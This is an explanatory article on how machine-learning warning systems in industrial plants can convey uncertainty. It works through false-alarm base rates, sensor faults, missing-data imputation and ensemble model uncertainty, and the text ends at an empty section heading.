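# Communicating uncertainty in AI warnings for safety-critical industrial decisions

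## What an industrial warning system does and how it can be wrong

An industrial warning system monitors measurements from a plant, a machine or a network and alerts a person when the measurements indicate danger, such as a gas leak, a failing pump or a vehicle about to hit something. Many alarms simply sound when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. The operator then knows something definite, but only about the instrument, for example that a pressure gauge reads above 12 bar.

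Some newer warning systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data. They combine many measurements into an estimate that something is wrong or soon will be. An estimate based on thousands of similar cases can look identical on the operator's screen to one based on hardly any. Operators will shut down healthy equipment if they treat every warning as certain, and they will miss strong warnings if they have learned from weak ones to ignore the system. Engineers and psychologists are therefore interested in warnings that show how far an operator can trust them.

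### From the sensor to the valve

A gas plant might use a model to look for leaks from a compressor. A detector near the compressor's seal converts the concentration of gas in the air into an electrical signal. The control computers turn the signal into a number and pass it to the model along with pressures, flows and temperatures. The model uses these readings to compute a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more they resemble past leaks. If the score is above a threshold, such as 0.7, a warning appears on the display. The operator compares the warning with other information, a step known as a cross-check, and then closes a valve, sends a colleague to look, or does nothing. An error early in this chain tends to affect every later step. If the detector has drifted, for example, the model still computes a normal-looking score from the wrong concentration.

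The operator also has limited time to respond. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how power grid operators deal with an overloaded line, which heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. Each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a warning comes 12 minutes before the deadline and the remedy takes nine minutes, the operator has three minutes for cross-checks.

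The automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip, is separate from this chain. It detects when the plant has passed a set limit and brings it to a safe state without waiting for anyone to act. In its guidance on control systems, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share a power supply or other parts, designers must account for failures that would disable both. At the gas plant, separate detectors and logic would close the valve at a fixed concentration, regardless of the model's score or the operator's decision. The AI should warn earlier, to give people time to deal with a problem before the trip has to. If the model's only gas detector were also used by the trip, the two would no longer be independent, because a fault in that detector could disable both.

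HSE also gives figures for how often operators fail to respond correctly. Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, though one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Accordingly, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm plus an operator's response as a low-integrity safeguard if the plant claims no more than a tenfold risk reduction from it. A plant that claims more must manage the combination as a full safety system.

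Current products change the middle of the chain. The Experion Operations Assistant, from the US automation company Honeywell, forecasts alarms. According to Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), the software searches the plant's history for a similar pattern of alarms and for the operator actions that resolved it, and a "runway" along the bottom of the screen displays what is likely to happen over the next few hours. Announcing the commercial launch in March, Honeywell (2026) reported that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant predicted alarm incidents on average 5 to 10 minutes before they would have happened. Honeywell (2025) had earlier reported that at one unit of TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead.

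Those figures measure timing. Neither announcement gives the number of false predictions or of alarms the system failed to predict, so five successes could have come with five false predictions or five hundred. Every vendor also faces the problem that an operator who acts on a forecast and prevents the event removes the best evidence that the forecast was right.

According to the brochure for Honeywell's *Experion Operations Assistant*, operators see only analysis and recommendations that an expert or senior operator has approved. Because the lead time is only a few minutes, this approval presumably happens before the warning appears. If so, the safeguard covers the advice in general, not whether it fits the current readings.

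Other products intervene at different points. Emerson's *Ovation AI Alarm Insight Agent* leaves a plant's existing alarms as they are and adds context to each one, with an initial suggestion of what to check. Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) introduced in June after a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, makes some decisions automatically. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, advises that plants almost certainly should not let large language models make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information. An operator who only takes advice from such a model can also receive false information, but can still catch the error before acting on it.

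HSE's old list of what every alarm should make clear covers the condition, the plant affected, the action required, the priority, the time and the status. The list does not include how likely the alarm is to be right. Operators hardly need to know this when a gauge is above its limit, but with forecasts they now do. A binary alarm cannot express this likelihood because it has only two states, silent and sounding.

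### Hits, misses and false alarms

The terms usually used to describe a warning system's performance come from signal detection theory, which studies how to pick out signals from noise. In any time interval, the danger is either present or absent, and the system either warns or stays silent. A warning when the danger is present is a hit, and silence when it is present is a miss. (In this passage, "miss" refers to the system's silence, not to an operator's failure to act on a warning.) A warning without danger is a false alarm, and silence without danger is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous intervals in which the system warns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe intervals in which it warns.

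Operators need to know something else: now that the warning has come, how likely is the danger? The answer is the predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be true. It depends on the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is how often the event occurs before anyone considers a warning:

predictive value = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all intervals that bring a true warning, and the bottom is the share that bring any warning at all. Suppose a process upset is present in 1 of every 200 hours, and the system has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 20,000 hours, a little more than two years, the counts are these:

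| | Upset present | No upset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 hits | 995 false alarms | 1,090 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 18,905 correct rejections | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Of 1,090 warnings, 95 are true, so the predictive value is about 9%, even though the system could fairly be called 95% accurate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because car collisions are rare, even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will produce mostly false warnings.

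Test results are also hard to apply to other settings because base rates differ. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which half of the products were faulty and the better of two alarm systems had a predictive value of 90%. If that system were used in a plant where 1 interval in 200 is dangerous, and its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its predictive value would drop to about 4%.

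Improving the hit rate barely raises the predictive value, which would still be about 9% if the system in the table caught all 100 upsets. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 32%. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* gives a similar example with a breathalyser, whose predictive value drops from 100% to 50% as the false-alarm rate rises from zero to 10%, falling most steeply at the start.

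The easy way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the system then misses more real events. Avoiding that tradeoff requires a better detector. If the model's scores for safe and for dangerous hours follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% also lowers the hit rate from 95% to about 83%. False alarms drop from 995 to 199, misses rise from 5 to 17, and the predictive value rises to about 29%. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on the plant. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) contrasts tests for dangerous bacteria in food, where a miss can put people in hospital, with production lines where a second inspection will catch what the first one missed and each false alarm creates waste.

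The number of false alarms in a shift also depends on how often the system checks. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces roughly 29 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% produces roughly three (*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, 2026).

It is also not always obvious which alarms should count as false. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) examines detectors on data from a nuclear plant, where many models raised the same false alarms. Two of these coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, which were unusual but harmless. Another fell on a day in March 2007 when high river flow and a spring tide made clogging likely, and staff may have prevented an emergency shutdown by stepping in early. That warning counts as an error in the record, though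 the danger may have been real.

Operators can therefore make two mistakes. One is to ignore the system, which is understandable when more than nine in ten warnings are false. HSE's assumption that operators fail one time in ten is for well-designed alarms and should not be applied to warnings like these. The other mistake is overtrust, which means following the system, or relying on its silence, more than its accuracy justifies. In the table, the system is silent for 18,910 hours and wrong in 5 of them. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges because of that record will be unprepared for those five. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors can distract operators and that dependence on AI can lead them to overlook whatever it overlooks. They also advise owners to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, as calculated above.

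### When 30% is not the same as 30%

A predictive value is an average over all warnings of the same kind. A model can do better by attaching a probability to each warning. Separating two kinds of uncertainty helps show what that probability leaves out.

Suppose a hundred pump bearings show exactly the same vibration, and 30 of them fail within a week. More records of the same signal would not help the model tell which 30 will fail. This random variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. A new temperature sensor might remove it, so what counts as random depends on what the plant measures. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. If its training data held only four bearings of this make, its estimate of 30% could be far off, and more records would improve it.

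The likelihood of danger is therefore different from the strength of the evidence for it. Evidence strength means how good and complete the basis for an estimate is.

Two leak warnings at the gas plant could each give a 30% probability of a leak but rest on different amounts of evidence. The first uses four working detectors, and the plant has records of 1,000 past episodes with similar readings, of which 300 were leaks. The 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate is about 27% to 33%. The second uses one working detector, while another is off for a routine self-test that will finish in two minutes. The plant has records of only ten comparable episodes, of which three were leaks, so the interval is about 7% to 65%.

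Suppose isolating the compressor costs $50,000 and an untreated leak costs $250,000 on average. Isolation is worth the cost whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 20%. The operator should isolate after the well-supported warning, because its whole range is above 20% and the control room has no more instruments to check. The range for the weakly supported warning extends from well below 20% to far above it, and a reading that could settle the matter will be available in two minutes. Waiting for that reading is better if the gas is not rising fast.

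An operator who must choose at once and can learn nothing more needs only the 30%, since the expected loss is the same in both cases. Evidence strength is worth displaying when there is still time to investigate, and it indicates where to look.

The evidence behind the error rates that vendors quote varies in strength. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculated how many normal samples a manufacturer needs to support a claimed false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, without assuming how the scores are distributed. With 150 samples, the lowest rate a manufacturer can support is 1.98%, and supporting a claim of 1% takes at least 299. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent normal samples would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops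 below 5% at 299 samples.

Evidence for a warning can be weak for five main reasons. A faulty sensor may give the model a wrong but plausible reading. Data may be missing because a network link has failed or an instrument is out for maintenance. The model's estimate is uncertain even with perfect inputs, because of random variation and gaps in what the model has learned. The plant may be running in conditions that have no close match in the training data, such as with a new raw material. And the evidence may conflict, as when one detector registers gas and a neighbouring one does not. These problems often occur together. During a restart, for example, instruments may still be coming back into service while the process passes through temperatures and flows that are rare in normal running.

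## Faulty sensors and missing data

A faulty sensor, like the drifted gas detector in the earlier example, can cause a model that is working as designed to produce wrong output. Some sensor faults are obvious on a trend display and do little harm. Faults that produce normal-looking readings are more dangerous.

### How sensors fail

Noise is random scatter around the true value. When the true value is near the threshold, noise makes a warning flicker on and off, which is irritating but easy to see. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but slows the response. A spike is an extreme reading, for example from electrical interference. It can set off a false alarm but lasts only seconds.

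Bias is a constant offset in a sensor's readings. A detector that always reads one percentage point low delays some leak warnings and suppresses others, while one that reads high causes false alarms. Drift is an offset that grows slowly, often as a probe gets dirty. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates seven kinds of sensor fault, notes that a bias can be left over from drift in earlier recordings. An operator who looks only at today's trend may then see nothing unusual.

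A stuck sensor repeats one value, and *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, notes that this value can lie inside the expected range. A gas detector stuck at 0.2% looks like a working detector in clean air, even during a leak.

A delayed reading is correct but arrives late. In the earlier example of the overloaded power line, the operator had three minutes for cross-checks, and a two-minute delay in the readings would leave only one minute. If only some inputs are late, the model also receives combinations of pressure and flow values that never occurred together.

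Sensor faults are harder to notice when the plant also uses the sensor for automatic control. Suppose a pressure gauge reads 0.5 bar too low. The controller raises the pressure until the gauge shows the target, so the reading looks normal while the vessel runs 0.5 bar too high. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on heating and ventilation in which a control loop could hide the signs of a biased sensor or shift them to other measurements.

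*OperAItor* (2026) describes how a sensor fault develops in a simulated chemical process. The monitoring software confirmed within a minute that a reactor-pressure sensor was biased, because its reading no longer fitted the other measurements. A larger deviation appeared at about 47 minutes, after the controller had been acting on the false pressure reading. By then the fault had caused a real process upset, so some of the abnormal readings were correct.

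Real instruments can drift a long way. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses two recordings from a water-treatment test facility, one of normal running and one with simulated attacks. Between the two recordings, the chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 times their normal spread because reagents ran low and probes fouled. With these analysers included and a scaling error in the software, only 16% of what the attack detector flagged was real. Removing the analysers and fixing the scaling error raised the detector's F1 score, which combines hit rate and predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.27 to 0.756. Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

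### What an input guard can catch

An input guard is a component that checks incoming data for faults before the model uses them. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, give their hydrogen-leak forecaster a guard with expert-written rules for missing values, wrong formats and flat lines. A fuller set of tests for the gas plant might look like this:

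| Test | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Flag a gas concentration below 0% or above 100% | Any wrong value inside the range |
| Rate of change | Flag a vessel temperature that jumps 40 °C in a second | Slow drift and small jumps |
| Flat line | Flag six identical readings in a row | A stuck sensor whose signal still carries a little electrical noise |
| Timestamp | Flag a reading more than 10 seconds old | An old reading that a network device has stamped with the current time |
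| Physical balance | Compare flow in, flow out and the change in tank level | Errors that cancel out or are smaller than the instruments' tolerance |

Accurate readings of real events can fail these tests too. A burst pipe can make pressure drop faster than the rate-of-change rule allows. A large leak can push a detector to the top of its scale, where a range test may treat the value as invalid. A leak also breaks the mass balance, since less material leaves through the meter than came in. A guard that deletes every reading that fails a test could delete the evidence of an accident. It is safer to keep the reading, mark it as suspect and report which test it failed.

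*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) examined how well software can identify why a reading is odd. The process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or something may have corrupted the value on its way to the software. Operators need to respond to a process change, maintenance staff to a failing instrument, and whoever runs the network to corrupted data. If the software confuses these causes, a technician may go out to a working sensor, or operators may react to a change that never happened.

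Klymenko proves that readings from a single sensor sometimes cannot show whether the process or the instrument has changed. A reading is the true value plus the instrument's bias plus noise. The readings from a tank therefore have exactly the same distribution whether the level rises by 1 cm an hour and the bias is constant, or the level is constant and the bias grows by 1 cm an hour. No test on those readings can tell the two cases apart better than chance. A sudden jump is easier to diagnose if engineers know how fast the process can change, because any faster jump must come from the instrument. For a slow change, the software needs a second measurement, such as the flow into and out of the tank, which indicates how fast the level should be rising.

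In Klymenko's simulations, software with one sensor per quantity detected 207 instrument drifts but attributed only 2 of them to the instrument. It attributed 176 to the process, which in a control room would mean 176 messages about changes that were not happening. With a second sensor that measured the rate of change, the software attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts (93%) to the instrument. When the bias jumped by twice the size of the normal noise, the one-sensor version identified the instrument as the cause in only 24% of detected cases for one simulated process and 12% for another. For jumps of at least five times the noise, it was right at least 97% of the time.

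The guard performed worse when Klymenko injected the same faults into recorded industrial signals. It detected 80.8% of events, down from 96.3% in simulation, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. It missed some events because it switched off its flat-line test on two of the eight channels, where healthy instruments round their output and so often repeat a value. The share of stuck values it caught across all channels therefore fell from 99.6% to 62.5%.

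Other tests also found that stuck sensors are easier to identify than sensors that are moderately wrong. On a simulated oilfield, *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) reports a perfect classification score of 1.00 for stuck sensors but only 0.41 to 0.56 for drift, sudden steps and wrong scaling. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a test on a simulated jet engine with drift and step faults. The method raised an alarm on only 36.9% of 10,707 faulty records, and less often on those with small errors. When it raised an alarm, it identified the right sensor 89.4% of the time. An alarm from such a method is therefore informative, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the sensors are healthy.

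### A reading near the limit

Even a sensor that passes every test has some error, which matters most near a limit. Suppose the limit is 4%, the lowest concentration at which hydrogen burns in air. If a detector reads *r* and its error has standard deviation *σ*, the chance that the true concentration is above the limit is

P(true value > 4%) = Φ((*r* − 4) / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a reading of 3.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, *z* is −1 and the chance is about 16%. Doubling the error gives these results:

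| Reading | Error 0.5 points | Error 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 4.5% | 84% | 69% |

Worse data move the estimated probability of danger towards 50%, because a very poor detector gives almost no information about whether the gas is above or below the limit. The estimate therefore rises when the reading is below the limit and falls when the reading is above it. If software automatically adjusted the stated danger in the same direction whenever a sensor degraded, lowering it would be wrong for the 3.5% reading and raising it would be wrong for the 4.5% reading.

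The result depends on the assumptions that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that nothing else is known about the concentration. If the detector has drifted so that it reads one percentage point low, a reading of 3.5% suggests a true value of around 4.5%, and with a *σ* of 0.5 the chance of being over the limit is 84% instead of 16%. Increasing *σ* does not correct for a bias in a known direction.

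Prior information can even reverse the effect of a worse sensor. Suppose concentrations at this spot normally vary around 1%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Combined with this prior, a reading of 3.5% gives a chance of about 1.3% with the better detector and 0.7% with the worse one. For a reading of 4.5%, the chance is 33% with the better detector and 4% with the worse one. The worse the detector, the more the estimate depends on what was normal before. This is reasonable on an ordinary day but dangerous if a leak has just started and the prior comes entirely from days without one.

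### Missing data

The effect of a missing reading depends on why it is missing. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) uses the statistician Donald Rubin's three categories. Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being lost, as when a network drops packets regardless of their content. They are missing at random if the chance of loss depends only on data that the plant does have. For example, a detector may often fail in hot weather while a thermometer records the heat. Data are missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the unseen values themselves, as when a fire destroys the sensor meant to report it.

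In industry, data may usually be missing not at random. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) lists sensor breakdowns, process shutdowns and instruments that report at different rates among the common patterns of missing data in chemical plants, and classes them as typically missing not at random.

A lost signal can itself be a warning. Suppose a detector's signal disappears in 1 of every 1,000 hours without a fire but in 40% of hours with one, and that there is a fire in 1 of every 10,000 hours. When the signal disappears, the chance of a fire rises from 0.01% to about 4%. That is still low, but it is nearly 400 times higher than before and would justify looking at a camera. If the operator knows that the detector is off for its routine self-test, the missing signal doesn't change the chance of a fire.

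Software that fills the gap with a number removes this information. Gupta (2026) studied the problem in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, using data from a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. In a disruption, the plasma escapes and dumps its energy into the walls, and the heat and electromagnetic pulses beforehand can disable sensors. For 50 runs that ended in disruption, Gupta blanked the last quarter of each stretch of data that the models used to make a prediction.

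A neural network that processes readings in time order raised the alarm before 52% of the disruptions when the data were complete, and before none when missing values were set to zero. It raised the alarm before 100% when the gaps were filled with each sensor's average from the training data, and before 96% when they were filled with the last valid reading.

A plant owner should be suspicious of a score of 100% with damaged data when the score with complete data was 52%. All 50 runs ended in disruption, so Gupta could not measure false alarms, and a system that sounded continuously would also have scored 100%. In a related test with half the data missing, filling the gaps with the average had made the network's forecasts less accurate. The experiment shows that the choice of filler can decide whether an alarm sounds, but not that averages are the right choice.

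Gupta also found that two of the tokamak's instruments were missing the same percentage of data in each of 300 sampled runs, because they shared a trigger. An operator who sees two inputs disappear at once may be looking at a single fault, and neither instrument can back up the other.

### Why one filled-in value hides uncertainty

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. If the software enters a single estimate, the model treats it like a measurement and computes the uncertainty of its output as if no data were missing. In multiple imputation, the software draws several plausible values, runs the model once with each, and combines the results, so the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty about the missing value.

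Suppose a model estimates the gas concentration beside the compressor and one of its inputs is missing. Five plausible values for that input give estimates of 2.6%, 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.8% and 4.2%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Rubin's rules combine them as follows:

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

Here *W* is the average variance within each run, *B* is the variance between the runs' estimates, and *m* is the number of runs. *W* is 0.25, *B* is 0.40 and *m* is 5, so the total variance is 0.73 and the standard deviation is about 0.85. A single fill with the middle value would give the same estimate of 3.4% but a standard deviation of only 0.5. With a limit of 4% and normal errors, the chance of being over the limit is about 24% with multiple imputation but 12% with the single fill, even though the single fill adds no information.

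*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* found the same pattern in methods for explaining a model's behaviour. Single imputation understated the variance, while multiple imputation brought coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, closer to its intended level. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests using the uncertainty of each filled-in value to decide what to measure again. At the gas plant, that could mean sending someone with a portable detector to the place where the five runs' estimates of the danger differ most.

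Multiple imputation does not solve the problem of the burnt sensor. If the software learned from ordinary operation, all five values it fills in will be ordinary, and their close agreement will be misleading. One remedy is a sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial on the method. Engineers could, for instance, add two percentage points to every filled-in concentration and rerun the model. If the warning changes from "no action" to "isolate the compressor", it depends on an assumption that engineers cannot check against the data.

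### Experiments with degraded sensors

Since 2025 several groups have deliberately corrupted models' inputs and measured the effect. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate a quantity no instrument measures directly, such as a chemical concentration in a reactor. It applied ten kinds of fault to one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity, in nine datasets. Stuck values multiplied the typical error the most, by 1.92 on average, and a mild form of clipping at the ends of the scale multiplied it the least, by 1.07.

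The results depended heavily on the dataset. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, six of the nine models had an average error within 1% of normal. On a battery dataset, every model's error at least doubled. The chemical plant supplies 33 measurements and the battery dataset only 7, so the plant's other measurements could probably compensate for one bad sensor. Even on the chemical plant, however, every model had at least one combination of sensor and fault that made it no better than always predicting the average.

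The model that was most accurate on clean data also had the largest increase in error under faults, by a factor of 2.11. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in forecasts of a wind turbine's output. Two models slightly outperformed a third on clean data, but the third had the lowest error when the inputs were faulty. A buyer who compares only clean-data accuracy could therefore choose the wrong product for a plant with ageing instruments.

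Sensor dropout can help a model cope with lost sensors by hiding randomly chosen sensors during training, so that the model learns not to depend on any one of them. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested it on event detection with eight sensors, measuring AUC, the chance that the model scores a random event above a random non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With four sensors gone, a normally trained model scored 0.741 and one trained with dropout scored 0.982. No training method can recover information that the remaining sensors do not carry, and with seven gone the scores were 0.543 and 0.586.

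Brandt and colleagues found that dropout worked best when the failed sensor was known. When the system replaced the bad channel with that channel's average, a dropout-trained model's error rose by 3.4%. Without that replacement, its error rose by 48% on average across the ten faults. The 3.4% figure assumes a reliable fault detector, but the jet-engine test above missed nearly two-thirds of faulty records.

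Faults are harder to detect when several data problems occur together. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich, 2026) describes a fault detector that reconstructs unmeasured quantities from the remaining sensors. In artificial networks of 30 components, it detected every fault even with four of each component's six outputs hidden. When the researchers combined the hidden outputs with noise, delays and weak faults, detection fell to 55%. Adding basic physical rules about the values raised detection to 72.5%. The related gain in finding the right cause was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons. Most of the other experiments damage inputs in only one way at a time, so their results are probably optimistic for a plant restarting after maintenance.

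A model can also take sensor quality into account when it computes its confidence. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* describes a model that gives less weight to unreliable sensors. The model diagnosed faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulation with 93.6% accuracy. Its stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy than in an otherwise identical model without this weighting.

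### What to tell the operator

A message such as "data quality: poor" gives an operator little to act on. A more useful one for the gas plant would be: "Leak probability 12%. Gas detector 2 has read exactly 0.2% since 14:05. Without detector 2, the estimate is 35%." The operator now knows which instrument to check and that its apparently reassuring reading is lowering the estimate.

The time shown should be when the fault began, as far as anyone can tell, because every estimate since then is suspect, including those behind earlier decisions to do nothing. For a stuck sensor, this is the last time the value changed. Drift has no clear beginning, so the display should give the date of the last successful calibration. If the software cannot tell a sensor fault from a real change, it should report that, as Klymenko's software does by returning "undetermined" with the evidence. Otherwise the operator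 may dismiss the start of a real leak as a detector fault.

The software can test how much the warning depends on the faulty input by rerunning the model with a range of plausible values for that input, as in multiple imputation. If the leak probability stays between 28% and 32%, the fault can wait for the maintenance crew. If it ranges from 5% to 60%, a reading from a portable detector is more useful than anything on the screen, if there is time to take one.

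## Uncertainty in the model's own estimates

A model can be wrong even when every sensor works and no data are missing, because it has learned from a limited number of past events. Engineers can estimate the likely size of its error and attach an interval to its forecast, such as a gas concentration of 2% to 6%. Different methods can give very different intervals for the same forecast, so the interval needs testing as much as the forecast does.

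### Why limited data leave a model uncertain

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A simple model for the gas plant has one parameter, *a*. It predicts that the concentration at a detector, in per cent, is *a* times the leak rate in grams per second. To find *a*, engineers release gas at known rates and choose the value that best fits the readings. Every reading includes noise, so another round of releases would give a slightly different value of *a*.

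If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the engineers release gas at rates *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the standard error of *a* is

*σ* / √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …)

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 percentage points and the four releases are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 grams per second. The squares of these rates add up to 1, so the standard error of *a* is 0.5. The effect of an error in *a* grows with the leak rate, so the prediction is uncertain by 0.2 points at 0.4 grams per second and by 0.6 points at 1.2. With 25 times as many releases at the same rates, this knowledge uncertainty drops to 0.04 and 0.12 points, but the 0.5-point scatter of the readings is random variation and stays the same.

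A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and many combinations of them can fit the same data about equally well. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) lists four sources of knowledge uncertainty: the particular sample of data, chance in training (such as the network's random starting values), a model that cannot represent the real process, and a change in conditions after training. Many methods for computing intervals do not account for this last source.

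More data of the same kind will not fix a model that cannot represent the process. If the concentration also depends on ventilation and the model has no ventilation input, data from more releases will not make up for the missing input. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an artificial process that depends on two inputs. A model trained on 50 samples with only one of the inputs had considerable knowledge uncertainty. Adding the second input reduced it substantially, and doubling the number of samples then reduced it further.

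### From parameters to an interval

The most direct way to see how uncertain a model is would be to train several versions of it, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The versions are usually neural networks that differ in their random starting values, and sometimes also in their training data. The spread of their predictions becomes part of the interval.

Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before training. The data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to parameter values that fit the data well. The prediction is a distribution averaged over the posterior, so its spread includes the uncertainty about the parameters. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so software approximates it. One common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction many times with a single network, switching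 off randomly chosen parts each time.

A Gaussian process applies the same idea to a whole curve or map. It assumes that values at nearby points are similar, and a function called a kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For two points a distance *d* apart, a common kernel is

*k* = *s*² × exp(−*d*² / (2*l*²))

where *s* is the standard deviation before any measurement and *l* is the distance over which values are related. Suppose *s* is 2 percentage points of gas, *l* is 1 metre, the expected concentration is zero, and one detector with a noise of 0.5 points reads 4%. The estimate at distance *d* is 4 × *k* / (*s*² + 0.5²), and its variance is *s*² − *k*² / (*s*² + 0.5²):

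| Distance from detector | Estimated concentration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.8% | 0.5 points |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 1.6 points |
| 3 m | 0.04% | 2.0 points |

The estimate at three metres is close to zero only because the calculation started from zero and the detector provides almost no information about that spot. A display that showed only the estimate would suggest clean air. The standard deviation shows how uncertain the estimate is, because it has returned to the 2 points assumed before any measurement.

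If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. At three metres, the interval runs from about −3.9% to 4.0%, but a concentration cannot be negative. The choice of distribution therefore matters near zero, where operators want to know whether a leak has started.

### Where the variance comes from

When each member of an ensemble predicts both a value and a variance, the total splits into two parts:

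total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' predictions

The first part estimates random variation, and the second estimates knowledge uncertainty. Rubin's rules for missing data have a similar form, with ensemble members in place of filled-in values. Suppose three networks forecast how many days a pump bearing will last. They might disagree, or they might agree that the bearing's life is hard to predict:

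| Predictions (days) | Variance of each | Average variance | Variance between predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 14 | 1 | 1 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |

In the first row, the predictions lie 4, 0 and 4 days from their average, so the variance between them is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3, or 10.7. Either ensemble would give the operator the same estimate, 10 days with a standard deviation of 3.4. If the uncertainty comes from differences between the networks' predictions, more records of similar bearings could reduce it. But if the networks all predict a large variance, the maintenance crew has to plan for a failure at any time between about 3 and 17 days, or install a sensor that measures something new.

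The interval from 3 to 17 days also gives a poor picture of the disagreement between the three networks. Each has a standard deviation of only one day, so a failure on day 8 is two standard deviations from the nearest predictions and fairly unlikely under all three. An engineer would learn more from the three separate forecasts. Three networks are also very few for estimating a variance. Dividing by two instead of three, as statisticians usually do for a small sample, would raise the variance between the predictions to 16 and the total to 17.

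*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) applies this split to models that forecast the remaining life of machinery. It also includes a single network that predicts its own variance. The interval this network produces leaves out knowledge uncertainty because there are no other networks' forecasts to compare with its own. The operator cannot tell this from the screen. Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, argue that a measure of uncertainty has limited value to people who don't understand its basis. The two bearing forecasts support their point, since they have the same total uncertainty but call for different work.

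### When the members share a mistake

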